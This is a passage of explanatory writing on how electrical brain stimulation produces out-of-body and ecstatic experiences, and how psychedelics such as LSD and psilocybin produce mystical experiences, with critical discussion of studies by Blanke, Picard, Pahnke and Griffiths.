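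This pattern is the best reason to believe that the current caused the experience. A patient who merely expected something strange would have no obvious reason to report falling at one strength of current and floating at another, or to stop feeling afloat when she closed her eyes. Unlike V.F., this patient wasn't having a seizure at the time, and Blanke and Thut add that the site was not at or near the source of her epilepsy. But she was one patient, and each episode lasted two seconds.

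### Leaving the body without seeing it

The next patient, a 63-year-old man without epilepsy, had tinnitus, a persistent ringing in the ear that no other treatment had relieved. Doctors in Antwerp had implanted an electrode over his right TPJ, hoping to suppress it. The ringing continued, but the current repeatedly made him feel that he was outside his body. De Ridder, Van Laere and colleagues (2007), in *Visualizing Out-of-Body Experience in the Brain*, describe the feeling as very consistent. Within a second of the current coming on, he felt himself to be about 50 centimetres behind his body and off to the left, whether he was sitting or lying down. He never saw his body from there and couldn't move the displaced self at will. He still saw the room from where his eyes were.

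Whether this was an OBE depends on the definition. Blanke and Thut require three things: the person seems to be outside their body, seems to see the world from a raised position, and sees their own body from there. The man in Antwerp had only the first, which De Ridder and colleagues count as enough. They suggest that the woman in Geneva saw her body because her electrode was further back, closer to the visual pathways.

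The feeling lasted 17 seconds on average, long enough for the researchers to measure blood flow in the man's brain with positron emission tomography (PET). They made 12 scans in a mixed order, six at the effective setting, three at a lower voltage, and three at the original voltage but with single pulses instead of rapid bursts. He felt that he had left his body only at the effective setting. Since there was some current in every scan, he can't have been responding simply to knowing the device was on.

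During the effective scans, blood flow was higher in two small areas of the right TPJ and the neighbouring temporal cortex. Weaker signs of activity appeared in the precuneus, on the inner surface of the brain towards the back, and in a region reaching from the thalamus to the cerebellum. De Ridder's team interprets this as the pattern of activity behind the feeling of being outside the body. The timing makes this interpretation less certain, because the current ran for 70 seconds and each scan covered the last 60, so the feeling usually ended less than ten seconds into the scan. Some of the extra blood flow may have been a response to the bursts of current rather than part of the experience.

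A third patient felt the presence of another person rather than leaving her own body. Shahar Arzy, Blanke and their colleagues published her case in 2006, and Blakeslee gives Blanke's account of it in *Out-of-Body Experience?*. The doctors were looking for language areas, so the electrode was on the left side this time. When they applied current, the woman turned her head to the right. This puzzled them because the electrode was nowhere near the areas that control movement. Blanke tried again and asked her why she was doing it. She said she had a weird sensation of another person lying beneath her on the bed, a young "shadow", more like a man than a woman, who neither spoke nor moved but wanted to interfere with her. The figure went away when Blanke switched off the current, and she turned to look for it each time he switched it back on.

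Martial and colleagues call this an illusion of the woman's own body and compare it to the beings that people meet in NDEs. In their view, she felt her body twice, once where it was and once just below, and took the second for a stranger. This is close to Persinger's theory of the sensed presence, except that he placed its source on the right side of the brain and this electrode was on the left. The resemblance to an NDE is limited, because people who have one often meet someone they recognize and love, while this woman met a silent figure who seemed to want to get in her way.

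### A failure to combine sight, touch and balance

A person lying in bed normally gets consistent information from their senses about where they are. They see their legs stretched out in front of them and feel the mattress underneath. Signals from the muscles and joints indicate the position of each limb, and signals from the balance organs of the inner ear indicate which way is down. The brain combines all this so smoothly that people rarely notice that being inside their body is a feeling.

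Blanke and his colleagues think that two things go wrong in an out-of-body experience (OBE). First, signals from sight, touch and the joints about the body conflict, so the person sees a body in one place and feels it in another. This alone would produce a double, or a body that seems displaced. Second, a disturbance of balance breaks the link between the space of the body and the space around it, so the person feels that they are floating and sees the room from where they seem to float. Blanke and Thut argue that an OBE requires both failures together.

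The Geneva woman's experience fits this theory quite well. The weaker current disturbed only her balance. The stronger one, at the same site, also changed her sense of position and her viewpoint, and what she saw and felt depended on whether she could see her limbs. The theory could also explain why the man in Antwerp never saw himself, if the current disturbed his sense of touch and balance but not his vision.

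Evidence from brain damage supports the same conclusion. Blanke and Thut mapped the damage or seizure source in 13 patients who had had OBEs, including both of Penfield's, and found that the areas overlapped most at the right TPJ. The map is rough because they had to mark the whole temporal lobe where an old report said only "right temporal". But they also report that every OBE patient in a study by Blanke's group had sensations of disturbed balance, as the theory requires.

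Blanke's group also showed healthy volunteers a drawing of a human figure with one hand marked. The volunteers had to imagine themselves in the figure's position and then say whether the marked hand was the left or the right. When the figure faced them, they had to imagine looking back towards where they really were, as people do in an OBE. In this condition their TPJs were active more strongly and for longer, about a third of a second after the drawing appeared. A patient whose seizures caused OBEs did the same task with electrodes in place, and the activity partly overlapped with the source of her seizures. So the TPJ seems to be involved when people imagine a viewpoint outside their body. The healthy volunteers did not feel that they had left their bodies, though, and the experiment can't show what turns imagining this into feeling it.

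### The Stanford studies

Most of these reports describe a single patient, and researchers are more likely to publish striking cases than dull ones. A group led by the Stanford neurologist Josef Parvizi has collected far more data, from a different part of the brain. In 2023 the group reported on nine patients whose sense of their bodily self changed when current passed through the anterior precuneus, the front part of the region that had shown weak activity in the Antwerp scans. The patients felt detached or unreal, and some felt as if they were floating in space.

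Lyu and colleagues' August 2026 study covers 18 years of stimulation at 660 sites in 63 people. The sites were in the precuneus and the neighbouring cingulate cortex, which runs along the inner surface of each hemisphere. The study shares some data with the earlier report, so the two aren't fully independent, but it also counts the sites where nothing happened.

| What the patient reported | Share of the 660 sites |
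|---|---|
| Simple sensation or movement in part of the body | 15.6% |
| Complex bodily state | 12.7% |
| Dizziness, light-headedness or nausea | 3.5% |
| Spinning | 1.7% |
| Blurred vision or lost concentration | 0.8% |
| Something that researchers could not classify | 1.5% |

At the other sites, nearly two-thirds of the total, the patients felt nothing. The 12.7%, or 84 sites, is not a rate of OBEs. The category includes the floating and detachment produced by stimulating the precuneus, but also a very different state produced by stimulating further forward in the cingulate cortex. In that state, patients had a sense of foreboding and sensations in the chest and neck, yet felt ready to face whatever was coming. The researchers grouped these states together because all involved the whole body and none could be reduced to a single sensation.

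Expectation can explain very little of what patients report during stimulation, since they reported an experience in only 3 of 1,837 sham trials. Sham helmets produced far more reports, probably because their wearers waited a long time, blindfolded, for something extraordinary, while surgical patients have only a second or two and are asked a neutral question. Suggestion can therefore strongly affect helmet wearers and still have almost no effect on surgical patients.

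The sites that produced experiences were interspersed with silent ones, sometimes only millimetres apart. The strength and duration of the current didn't differ significantly between the two, so stronger current didn't explain why only some sites produced experiences. To look for another explanation, the researchers sent single pulses into the same regions in 28 of the patients, about 42 pulses at each site, and recorded which other parts of the brain responded. They then compared each site that had produced an experience with a silent one no more than 5 millimetres away.

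Responsive sites had stronger connections than unresponsive ones to the posterior insula, which represents bodily sensations. The insula is a folded region of cortex hidden beneath the temporal and frontal lobes. Connections to its anterior part made no significant difference. The researchers conclude that activating a patch of cortex changes what a person feels only if the patch belongs to the right circuit.

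This is well supported for simple sensations such as tingling, but the evidence is thinner for complex states such as floating and detachment, which varied so much that the researchers left them out of their most detailed comparison. They found, however, that sites for complex states tended to receive more signals than they sent, while sites for simple sensations sent more than they received. This would make sense if a feeling about the whole body depends on combining many signals, as Blanke also proposes. But the researchers did not block any of these connections to see whether the experience would disappear, so the study is better evidence of which circuits accompany an experience than of which ones are necessary for it.

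When Blanke and Thut wrote their review, no one had reported an OBE after stimulation of the left hemisphere. At Stanford, stimulating either hemisphere was equally likely to produce some kind of experience, though the network containing the stimulated sites was more strongly connected on the right.

### Is there an out-of-body centre?

Romand and Ehret (2023), in *Neuro-functional modeling of near-death experiences in contexts of altered states of consciousness*, go beyond the evidence when they conclude that the generation of out-of-body experiences can be localized in the temporoparietal junction. Dary and Lopez (2023), in *Understanding the neural bases of bodily self-consciousness*, describe a review of studies from 1937 to 2022 that found 221 patients whose sense of their bodily self changed under stimulation. Many of them had milder disturbances than an out-of-body experience, such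 as feeling that a limb was not their own. The stimulation sites clustered in six areas, including the inferior parietal lobule (which contains the angular gyrus), the precuneus, the posterior insula and the middle part of the cingulate cortex.

Evidence from spontaneous seizures is similar. In *Near-Death Experiences*, Pehlivanova and Greyson (2025) discuss 100 patients with temporal lobe seizures, seven of whom had vaguely lost awareness of their bodies during a seizure. Only one of them felt that she had left her body and saw it from outside, and her brain damage did not involve the TPJ. Pehlivanova and Greyson take this as evidence against the idea that the temporal lobe produces NDEs, but it is better evidence against a single centre for OBEs. Her OBE still accompanied a seizure, and a network that includes the TPJ could fail at more than one point.

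Electric current can activate a brain circuit, but it can also stop the circuit from doing its normal work. Surgeons use this second effect to locate language areas, by finding where the current makes a talking patient stop. An OBE during stimulation therefore doesn't show that the TPJ produces OBEs when it is active. The TPJ may instead normally prevent them by keeping the self and the body in the same place.

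Blanke's theory is of the second kind, since it explains the OBE as a failure. The increased blood flow in the Antwerp scans is compatible with this theory, because blood flow measures how active the region is but not whether it is working properly. De Ridder and colleagues refer to both activation and disrupted integration in the same discussion. Just as a jamming signal fills a radio frequency and drowns out the broadcast, bursts of current could make neurons fire hard in a pattern that is useless for working out where the body is.

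The current may also affect tissue far from the electrode. The Stanford pulses set off responses in many other regions, and the researchers used pulses a fifth as long as those in an earlier study of the cingulate cortex to reduce the spread into nearby nerve fibres. All this makes it hard to tell which tissue was responsible for the experience, or whether that tissue was more or less active than usual, but it doesn't weaken the claim that the current caused the experience. Kastrup favours the view that the tissue was less active.

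### Do these experiences match spontaneous ones?

The main critics of this evidence are Marieta Pehlivanova and Bruce Greyson of the University of Virginia, who argue that electrical stimulation produces something very different from the OBEs in NDEs. They are responding to NEPTUNE, a model of NDEs that Martial's group published in 2025, and in particular to two studies it cites, by De Ridder's team and by Arzy's. They say that patients under stimulation still feel that their consciousness is inside the body and see from their normal viewpoint. If these patients see a double, it stays still, whereas people in an NDE often seem to move about freely. Pehlivanova and Greyson add that the patients regard the event as an illusion, while people who have had an NDE insist that it was real.

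They put the point more strongly in a reply to Martial's group, quoted in UVA School of Medicine's *New Model Fails to Explain Near-Death Experiences, Scientists Say* (2026). They see no evidence that stimulation has ever produced accurate perception of anything hidden from the eyes, perception that persists with the eyes closed, or perception "from an out-of-body perspective". They add that all three occur in spontaneous OBEs.

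Much of this fits the man in Antwerp, apart from the claim that the self stays inside the body. It fits the woman in Geneva less well.

| Feature | Woman in Geneva | Man in Antwerp |
|---|---|---|
| Felt located outside the body | Yes, under the ceiling | Yes, 50 cm behind it |
| Saw the room from there | Yes | No |
| Saw own body | Legs and lower trunk only | No |
| Moved about at will | Not reported | No |
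| Continued with eyes closed | No | Not reported |
| Perceived hidden things accurately | No test reported | No test reported |
| Duration | 2 seconds | 17 seconds on average |

She did report seeing from an out-of-body perspective, and researchers accept the same kind of evidence from people who have had an NDE. Pehlivanova and Greyson could reply that they meant *accurate* perception. Nobody showed that her view from the ceiling contained anything she couldn't have known from the bed, so her case wouldn't contradict their statement if they meant that. But the statement would then have no bearing on whether her experience felt like a spontaneous OBE, since two experiences can feel alike even if only one of them is accurate.

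They are right that her OBE depended on having her eyes open, while people describe spontaneous OBEs during anaesthesia and unconsciousness. This difference suggests that the current shifted the place she seemed to be seeing from without creating a new scene. This evidence comes from one patient, however, and stimulating a site deeper in the visual system might give a different result.

The point about hidden things is weaker than it sounds, because nobody reports having placed a target on top of a cupboard for these patients to find, and two seconds is not much time to look for one. The accuracy of the perceptions reported in NDEs is also disputed. Martial and colleagues hold that no study has verified them with sufficiently rigorous methods.

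A patient with electrodes in her head knows why she suddenly feels she is on the ceiling, while a person whose heart has stopped has no such explanation. The same feeling could therefore lead the first to call it an illusion and the second to call it real. Near-death experiences may also be more convincing to those who have them, as many of those people maintain, but the patients' verdicts can't show this while their circumstances differ so much.

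How closely OBEs induced by stimulation resemble spontaneous ones depends on which spontaneous ones are compared. About one healthy person in ten has had an OBE, and Blanke and Thut quote a typical account from someone who was about to fall asleep. This person described suddenly being at ceiling level, looking down at their body in bed, then becoming frightened and immediately returning. Apart from its cause, this experience is very similar to the one in Geneva. The OBEs that people describe after a cardiac arrest are often longer, include a sequence of events in the room, and may lead to a light or a meeting with the dead. No patient has reported anything like that from electrical stimulation of the TPJ.

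Martial and colleagues place such experiences on a spectrum from a feeling of splitting to watching one's own body from a completely detached position, and they acknowledge that no study has fully replicated the OBE that people report in NDEs. They think this may be because the electrodes acted on one small area. A dying or oxygen-starved brain changes in many regions at once and may release large amounts of serotonin, dopamine and other transmitters, which could alter how leaving the body feels and what it seems to mean. This is a plausible explanation of why the match is incomplete, but it doesn't make the match any closer. It also implies that something acting on the whole brain should produce an experience closer to an NDE than an electrode does.

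## Electric current in the insula and ecstatic experience

Electrical brain stimulation has come closer to reproducing mystical experiences than near-death experiences. The relevant site is the dorsal (upper) part of the anterior insula, which represents the body's internal state and contributes to felt emotion. Neurologists were drawn to this area by a rare kind of epilepsy.

### Seizures that begin with bliss

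A focal seizure starts in one part of the brain and often spreads. Its first stage, the aura, usually lasts less than half a minute, and only the patient notices it, perhaps as an odd smell or a wave of fear. In ecstatic epilepsy, the aura is a state of bliss and clarity. Gschwind and Picard (2016), in *Ecstatic Epileptic Seizures*, found 52 published cases. Fabienne Picard, the Geneva neurologist behind much of this research, thinks the condition is underreported because patients struggle to describe their auras and worry that doctors will think they are mentally ill. She had identified about 30 patients herself by the time she wrote *Ecstatic or Mystical Experience through Epilepsy* (2023).

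One patient compared his auras to a continuous series of "aha!" moments, with a "certainty immune to rational doubt". Another felt he was in a radiant sphere, in moments "without beginning and without end", though his relatives told him they lasted two or three minutes. Patients also describe warmth rising from the feet to the head, or a sensation of velvet. Those who still notice their surroundings see colours and outlines more sharply, and some feel united with everything around them. One patient stopped fearing death, one changed his religious beliefs, and one admitted taking less of her medication to have more seizures.

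Picard first thought intense joy was the core of the experience. After longer interviews, she concluded that the feeling of certainty comes first and the joy follows from it.

These auras have the four marks that William James listed. Patients can't find words for them, feel that they have understood something, return to normal within minutes, and have little control over them, although a few can set one off with a pleasant thought. Only some patients report the unity that Stace required. Gschwind and Picard summarize one of the 52 cases only as a "pleasant feeling", and several others resemble an orgasm more than a revelation. Stace would therefore have called only some ecstatic auras mystical.

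### From the temporal lobe to the insula

Some leading epilepsy specialists, including Penfield, once denied that ecstatic seizures existed. Those who accepted that they did usually located the seizures in the temporal lobe, where many patients who had them also had tumours or abnormal electrical activity.

But some cases didn't fit. One patient went on having ecstatic auras after surgeons had removed the scarred inner part of the temporal lobe. Another began having them only after an operation on the left frontal lobe. Gschwind and Picard explain such cases by distinguishing the place where a seizure starts from the place that produces its first symptoms. A seizure can start in a part of the temporal lobe that produces no symptoms, so the patient notices it only when it spreads to another region.

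In 2009 Picard and A. D. Craig proposed that the other place was the insula, because patients reported physical well-being and a heightened sense of themselves, and the insula was known to contribute to both. Scans of two patients during ecstatic seizures then found increased blood flow in or near the front of the insula. In one of them, blood flow also increased in the temporal lobe, so the scans could not confirm the proposal.

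Better evidence came from a 23-year-old woman in Marseille who had had ecstatic auras since she was 12. Her doctors had implanted electrodes in the right temporal lobe and the insula. *Epilepsy and Ecstatic Experiences* (Picard, Bossaerts and Bartolomei, 2021) reports that during a seizure, the discharge began in the inner temporal lobe and reached the dorsal anterior insula in less than a second, just as her ecstatic symptoms started. That gap is too short for timing alone to show which region was responsible, so stimulating the two regions separately was a better test.

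### Replaying a known aura

Three seconds of current in the woman's dorsal anterior insula brought on her aura, and repeating the stimulation brought it on again. She reported "a very pleasant funny sensation of floating and a sweet shiver" in her arms, according to Jarrett's *Targeted brain stimulation provokes feelings of bliss* (2013). Current in the amygdala, in the inner temporal lobe, made her anxious, and no other site produced the ecstatic effect. The stimulation caused no after-discharge.

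Picard and her colleagues presented this in 2013 as the first time that brain stimulation had produced bliss, though there was a partial precedent. Gschwind and Picard list a patient of Mullan and Penfield who, when current passed through his right anterior insula, felt the same "increased awareness" as in his seizures. The woman in the 2013 case didn't mention unity or insight in her own description, and the case depends on her recognizing the feeling as her usual aura.

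Bartolomei and colleagues added two more Marseille patients in 2019. All three had ecstatic epilepsy, and in all three only stimulation of the dorsal anterior insula, at 1.5 to 2.1 mA, reproduced the aura, according to the abstract in Neuroscience News' *Does stimulation of the brain's dorsal anterior insular trigger ecstasy?*. The team also measured how closely activity in different regions was coordinated before and after one stimulation in each patient. Coordination increased, and the dorsal anterior insula most often led the other regions. This is weak evidence that the insula also leads during spontaneous ecstasy, because the researchers had applied the current there.

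By 2023 Picard knew of at least six patients with ecstatic epilepsy whose auras doctors had reproduced this way. More such cases can't show that a small current would have the same effect in other people, because years of seizures may have altered the circuits around these patients' insulas. The patients also know their auras well and might recognize one from a slight resemblance. According to *The Insula* (2021), a review of stimulation research, most studies of the region count only responses that differ from the patient's own aura and leave no after-discharge, to reduce the chance of studying tissue changed by epilepsy. Under that rule, none of the three Marseille patients' responses would count.

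### Patients who had never had an ecstatic seizure

The Geneva team avoided this difficulty by studying a 51-year-old man whose seizures began with tightness in the chest and had never included ecstatic feelings. In *Insular Stimulation Produces Mental Clarity and Bliss*, Nencha, Spinelli and colleagues (2022) describe stimulating sites along nine electrodes in the left side of his brain for three seconds at a time. He didn't know when the current was on or how strong it was.

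At one site in the dorsal anterior insula, currents of up to 1.5 mA had no effect. At 2 mA the patient's trunk tingled slightly, and at 2.5 mA he felt as if he were falling a little way into a void. Each of the three times the current was between 2.7 and 3 mA, he felt blissful and clear-headed. Everything seemed simpler, and he thought he could deal with many problems at once. He said that his consciousness had suddenly grown and that it was "like looking at infinity". He also felt connected to everything around him. He began describing this a second or two after the current stopped. Stimulation at neighbouring contacts on the same electrode had no such effect.

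Afterwards he filled in the Mystical Experience Questionnaire (MEQ).

| Part of the MEQ | His score | Maximum | Percentage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unity, insight and sacredness | 67 | 75 | 89% |
| Positive mood | 19 | 30 | 63% |
| Loss of time and space | 30 | 30 | 100% |
| Ineffability | 14 | 15 | 93% |
| Total | 130 | 150 | 87% |

He passed the 60% threshold on every part, so he had a "complete" mystical experience by the questionnaire's standard. He only just passed on mood, but gave the highest possible ratings to the statements about meeting ultimate reality and gaining intuitive knowledge. This fits Picard's view that certainty is more central than joy. His report is also much stronger evidence of a mystical experience than the Marseille woman's shiver, because he described unity and insight without having had an ecstatic aura to compare them with.

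His seizures started in the hippocampus and amygdala, and probably not in the insula, since he had been free of them for 18 months after surgeons removed the front of his left temporal lobe and left the insula in place. But they had spread to his insula about seven seconds after they started, usually while he was asleep. Nencha and colleagues conclude that he was not predisposed to ecstasy. He was certainly less predisposed than the Marseille patients, but many seizures had still reached his insula.

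Picard, Mulatti and colleagues described three more patients without ecstatic epilepsy in a conference abstract, *Induction of ecstatic phenomena via insular direct electrical stimulation* (2026). They say only two such cases had been reported before, which brings the total to five. In all three new patients, the effect was repeatable and occurred without an after-discharge.

| Patient | Site | Current | What the patient described |
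|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva, 2022 | Left dorsal anterior insula | 2.7–3 mA | No limits, everything connected |
| First in the 2026 abstract | Left anterior insula | 1–1.5 mA | A summer day in a meadow with her daughter, when all is well |
| Second in the 2026 abstract | Front edge of the right posterior long gyrus | 2.5–4 mA | Being one with the whole universe |
| Third in the 2026 abstract | Right dorsal anterior insula | 2–2.5 mA | Intense serenity and happiness |

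These cases make it harder to argue that only a brain changed by ecstatic seizures can respond in this way. Picard's team suggests that everyone may have the same "ecstatic network". But of the three new patients, only the second described anything Stace would have recognized as mystical, and the posterior long gyrus is at the back of the insula, not in the dorsal anterior part. The first and third reported great happiness, which isn't enough for a mystical experience. The abstract gives no MEQ scores that might show whether they felt more.

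Picard also mentions a patient who felt "like an eternity" was passing when doctors stimulated the middle of the right insula, and who compared this to taking LSD and mushrooms as a teenager. Picard thinks this may have been a mystical experience, but a distorted sense of time is only one part of such an experience.

### How a silenced error signal could feel like certainty

Picard's explanation builds on predictive processing, the theory that researchers also use to explain the sham helmet's effects. Some of the brain's predictions concern the inside of the body, such as the next heartbeat or breath. Her account has five steps:

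1. Signals from inside the body arrive at the back of the insula and pass forward. An earlier experiment with cold on the hand illustrates the change along the way: activity at the back followed the actual temperature, while activity at the front followed how cold it felt.
2. The anterior insula compares the signals with the brain's predictions. A difference between them is a prediction error, and large errors go with a feeling of uncertainty.
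3. Electric current, like a seizure, makes the neurons there fire in step. Neurons that are all doing the same thing can't represent the difference between two signals, so the errors stop.
4. For the rest of the brain, this is the same as if every prediction had been perfect.
5. Because the insula combines signals from the body with information about the surroundings, the feeling that nothing is amiss extends to the world. The person has no doubts, and feels blissful and at one with everything.

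Similarly, a smoke alarm with a flat battery is as quiet as a working one in a house where nothing is burning.

Picard also offers a second version, in which the insula tracks surprise in general, meaning errors that are larger than expected. Someone watching a thriller expects their heart to race, so a racing heart is no surprise. A surprise normally prompts other brain systems to revise their predictions. If current or a seizure blocks the surprise signal, nothing seems to need revising, and the person feels in complete control. *Insights from Ecstatic Epilepsy* (Sooter, Seragnoli and Picard, 2024) connects the seizures more broadly with metacognitive feelings, which are feelings about one's own thinking, such as being sure.

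Both versions explain why someone can feel certain without being certain of anything in particular. One woman with ecstatic seizures saw a wise figure who presented her with her mission in life, which seemed extremely important, though she couldn't make out the details. Her case is easier to explain if the current removes doubt than if it supplies new ideas.

Anxious people tend to have more activity in the dorsal anterior insula, yet blood flow there also rises during ecstatic seizures. Picard can explain this apparent contradiction by arguing that activity during a seizure is too uniform for the region to work normally, much as current in the temporoparietal junction may disrupt the sense of where the body is. Still, her team relies on patients' reports and the insula's known functions to infer that the error signal is missing. The recordings from Marseille measured coordination between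 regions, not this signal. A direct test would be to show that the insula's response to an unexpected change in heartbeat or breathing disappears during ecstasy.

### How rarely it works

Current in the insula seldom causes ecstasy, which is the largest obstacle for the theory. The Geneva team stimulated the dorsal anterior insula in five other patients under similar conditions, and none became ecstatic. In *The origin of pleasant sensations*, Villard, Dary and colleagues reviewed 10,106 stimulations across the brains of 329 patients. Only 13 stimulations, in nine patients, felt pleasant, while 111 caused negative emotions. The dorsal anterior insula and the amygdala stood out among the pleasant sites, which supports Picard's choice of region, but pleasant sensations are a much broader category than ecstasy. Current in the anterior insula has also repeatedly made one patient cry with profound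 sadness.

Gschwind and Picard suggest that ecstasy requires a large part of the anterior insula to be involved, whereas an electrode affects only a few cubic millimetres. This would explain why stimulation can fail to induce ecstasy, but it doesn't fit well with the cases where it succeeds. In the Geneva man, a weak current worked at one pair of contacts and failed at the neighbouring ones, which suggests that the exact spot matters more than the amount of tissue. At Stanford, too, sites that produced a response were sometimes only millimetres from sites that didn't. Individual differences in brain connectivity, which Picard and her co-authors also propose, seem a more promising explanation.

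Bartolomei's team chose its three patients because stimulation had made them ecstatic. The 2026 abstract describes ecstatic cases collected retrospectively from several hospitals, but doesn't give the number of patients who had felt nothing. These reports can therefore show that the effect occurs, but not how often.

Nencha and colleagues hid the timing of the current but describe no sham trials. The best controls now in use are stricter. For *Functional Architecture of the Human Insula Revealed by Causal Intracranial Mapping* (2026), researchers sat out of the patient's sight, set the equipment silently and included sham trials. Suggestion is still unlikely to explain Nencha and colleagues' result, because the man's sensations changed with the strength of the current, and surgical patients almost never report anything during a sham.

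All these patients had epilepsy, because doctors have no medical reason to put electrodes in a healthy insula. This may matter less than it seems. *Topographical map of subjective states evoked by focal seizures and electrical stimulation* (Duong, Daliri and colleagues, 2025) found that stimulating insular sites involved in seizures produced a very similar map of sensations to stimulating normal sites. But these were mostly gut feelings, pain, temperature and other bodily sensations, so the study can't show that the same is true of ecstasy. Bartolomei hopes that doctors will eventually be able to stimulate the site from outside the skull, which would let them try this in people without epilepsy.

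## Psychedelic drugs and mystical experience

Doctors put electrodes only in the brains of patients who need them, but researchers can give a drug to healthy volunteers, conceal which drug it is and compare groups. They have therefore tested psychedelics much more systematically than electric current in the insula. Most research on mystical experience involves the classic psychedelics, such as psilocybin (from "magic" mushrooms), LSD and mescaline (from the peyote cactus).

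### From the receptor to the experience

LSD and psilocybin pass from the gut into the blood and then into the brain, where they bind to several kinds of receptor. The most important seems to be the 5-HT2A receptor, a protein on many cortical neurons that normally responds to serotonin, one of the brain's chemical messengers. When either drug activates this receptor, the neurons respond differently to the signals they receive, and communication between brain regions changes. People usually notice the effects within about an hour. At high doses, some people report that the boundary between themselves and everything else has disappeared.

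In *Changes in global and thalamic brain connectivity in LSD-induced altered states*, Preller and colleagues (2018) measured how LSD changed communication between brain regions in 24 healthy people. The regions that combine different kinds of information became less coordinated with the rest of the brain, while the regions for sensation and movement became more coordinated. This shows that the brain changes and the experience occur together, but not how they are related. An overwhelming experience might itself alter brain activity. LSD also acts on other serotonin receptors and on dopamine receptors, and any of these might be responsible.

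To test whether LSD's effects depend on the 5-HT2A receptor, researchers give it with ketanserin, a blood-pressure drug that occupies the receptor without activating it. LSD still reaches the brain but can't act on the blocked receptors. When Preller's volunteers took both drugs, they had neither the psychedelic experience nor the changes in brain connectivity.

In *Acute dose-dependent effects of lysergic acid diethylamide*, Holze, Vizeli and colleagues (2020) gave 16 volunteers six sessions each: one with placebo, four with different doses of LSD, and one with the highest dose, 200 micrograms, an hour after ketanserin. Ketanserin reduced the effects of 200 micrograms to roughly those of 25 micrograms, although the LSD was still in the body. Its average peak level in the blood was 4.4 nanograms per millilitre with ketanserin and 3.9 without it, which is not a significant difference.

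Blocking a receptor gives stronger evidence of cause than a correlation does, because it changes one step in the causal chain and leaves the earlier steps unchanged. With ketanserin, the same people took the same dose of LSD in the same hospital and had the same amount in their blood, but the experience almost disappeared. If the experience had come from LSD's action on dopamine receptors, ketanserin should have made little difference.

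Ketanserin can also cut short an experience that has already begun. In *Ketanserin Reverses the Acute Response to LSD*, volunteers took it an hour after the LSD, and the effects lasted an average of 3.5 hours instead of 8.5. The effects still reached a similar peak, but the sense of the self dissolving and the distortions of sight and time faded much sooner. *Trip killers*, a 2026 review of ways to end a psychedelic session, cites other experiments in which ketanserin prevented the effects of psilocybin and mescaline. The mescaline experiment used the Mystical Experience Questionnaire (MEQ). According to *Acute dose-dependent effects of mescaline in a double-blind placebo-controlled study*, scores rose with the dose, up to 800 milligrams, and ketanserin reduced them.

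Ketanserin also affects other receptors, so blocking a psychedelic's effects with it doesn't by itself prove that 5-HT2A is responsible. But Preller's team found that LSD's effects across the cortex matched the activity pattern of the gene for this receptor, which supports 5-HT2A's role. Ketanserin also doesn't cancel every effect of a psychedelic. *Depression, Mindfulness, and Psilocybin* summarizes an experiment by Carter and colleagues on binocular rivalry, in which each eye sees a different picture and the two alternate in awareness. Psilocybin slowed the alternation in ten volunteers. Ketanserin reduced their hallucinations but did not restore the normal speed.

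The last step, from altered connectivity to a feeling of unity, is the least understood. Ketanserin prevents both, so activation of the receptor must come before both, but the altered connectivity might accompany the feeling without producing it. To test this, researchers would have to cause the same change in connectivity in some other way and see whether people still felt at one with everything.

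### Good Friday, 1962

Walter Pahnke, a physician and minister studying for a doctorate at Harvard, wanted to know whether psilocybin could cause mystical experiences in religious people in a religious setting. *Pahnke's "Good Friday Experiment"* (Doblin, 1991) describes how Pahnke tested this in the basement chapel of Boston University. He arranged 20 Protestant theology students in matched pairs, and a helper tossed a coin to decide which member of each pair would receive 30 milligrams of psilocybin. The other received nicotinic acid, which makes the skin flush. The students expected any placebo to be inactive, so Pahnke hoped the flush would convince the control group that they had taken psilocybin. All the students then listened to a two-and-a-half-hour Good Friday service from the chapel upstairs.

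The trick worked at first. One student in the control group felt a burning sensation and thought he had taken the psychedelic, and his friend, who felt nothing, agreed. About 45 minutes later, the friend was marvelling at candles that looked ordinary to the first student. By the end of the day, all 20 participants had correctly worked out what they had taken.

Four of the ten students on psilocybin, and none in the control group, had a "complete" mystical experience, which for Pahnke meant scoring at least 60 to 70% in every category of his questionnaire. Six months later, the psilocybin group's average score across the categories was 61%, compared with 12% for the control group. Twenty-five years later Doblin, a campaigner for psychedelic research, identified 19 of the 20 participants, interviewed 16 and gave them the questionnaire again. This time the psilocybin group averaged 67% and the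 control group 12%. All seven psilocybin participants he interviewed described the experience as a high point of their spiritual lives.

Doblin couldn't interview three of the psilocybin participants, including the man who had the worst time. After a sermon about the duty to tell people of the man on the cross, this student left the building, perhaps to do so, and struggled with the staff who tried to bring him back. Pahnke injected him with a tranquilizer and never reported the injection. Five of the seven participants Doblin did interview also remembered fearing at times that they were dying, going mad or too weak to endure the experience. Pahnke wrote little about these fears in his thesis.

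Pahnke's design makes it hard to separate the drug's effect from that of suggestion. One of the two staff members looking after each small group had also taken psilocybin, because Pahnke's adviser, Timothy Leary, insisted on it. Doblin fairly replies that Pahnke meant to test psilocybin and suggestion together, but their separate contributions remain unknown. Still, the same preparation, chapel and sermon did not give anyone in the control group a complete mystical experience.

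A member of the control group later took psilocybin in another of Pahnke's studies, in a hospital room with no religious symbols. He remembered laughing with joy and sensing that the music and the objects around him were all part of the same thing. A single recollection is weak evidence, but it suggests that the chapel was not necessary either.

### The Johns Hopkins trials

In 2006 Roland Griffiths and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University published a more careful experiment with 36 volunteers who had never taken a hallucinogen. The volunteers took a high dose of psilocybin (30 milligrams per 70 kilograms of body weight) in one session and methylphenidate (Ritalin), a stimulant that also has noticeable effects, in another. *Tripping on nothing* (Olson, Suissa-Rocheleau and colleagues, 2020) reports that most of them had a mystical experience after psilocybin, compared with 11% after methylphenidate.

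Griffiths's team then tested different doses on 18 people, who each had five sessions a month apart. Half received the active doses in ascending order and half in descending order, with a placebo session somewhere in the sequence. Neither the volunteers nor the main session guides knew about this arrangement. The volunteers lay on a couch with an eye mask and headphones, and the guides encouraged them to focus on their inner experience.

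| Psilocybin per 70 kg of body weight | Average mystical experience score | People with a complete mystical experience |
|---|---|---|
| None (placebo) | 21% | 0 of 18 |
| 5 mg | 45% | 1 of 18 |
| 10 mg | 52% | 2 of 18 |
| 20 mg | 68% | 8 of 18 |
| 30 mg | 76% | 10 of 18 |

Thirteen of the 18 had a complete experience at one or both of the two highest doses. Drug Policy Facts' *Psilocybin and Mystical Experiences* quotes the team contrasting this with how rarely such experiences happen spontaneously.

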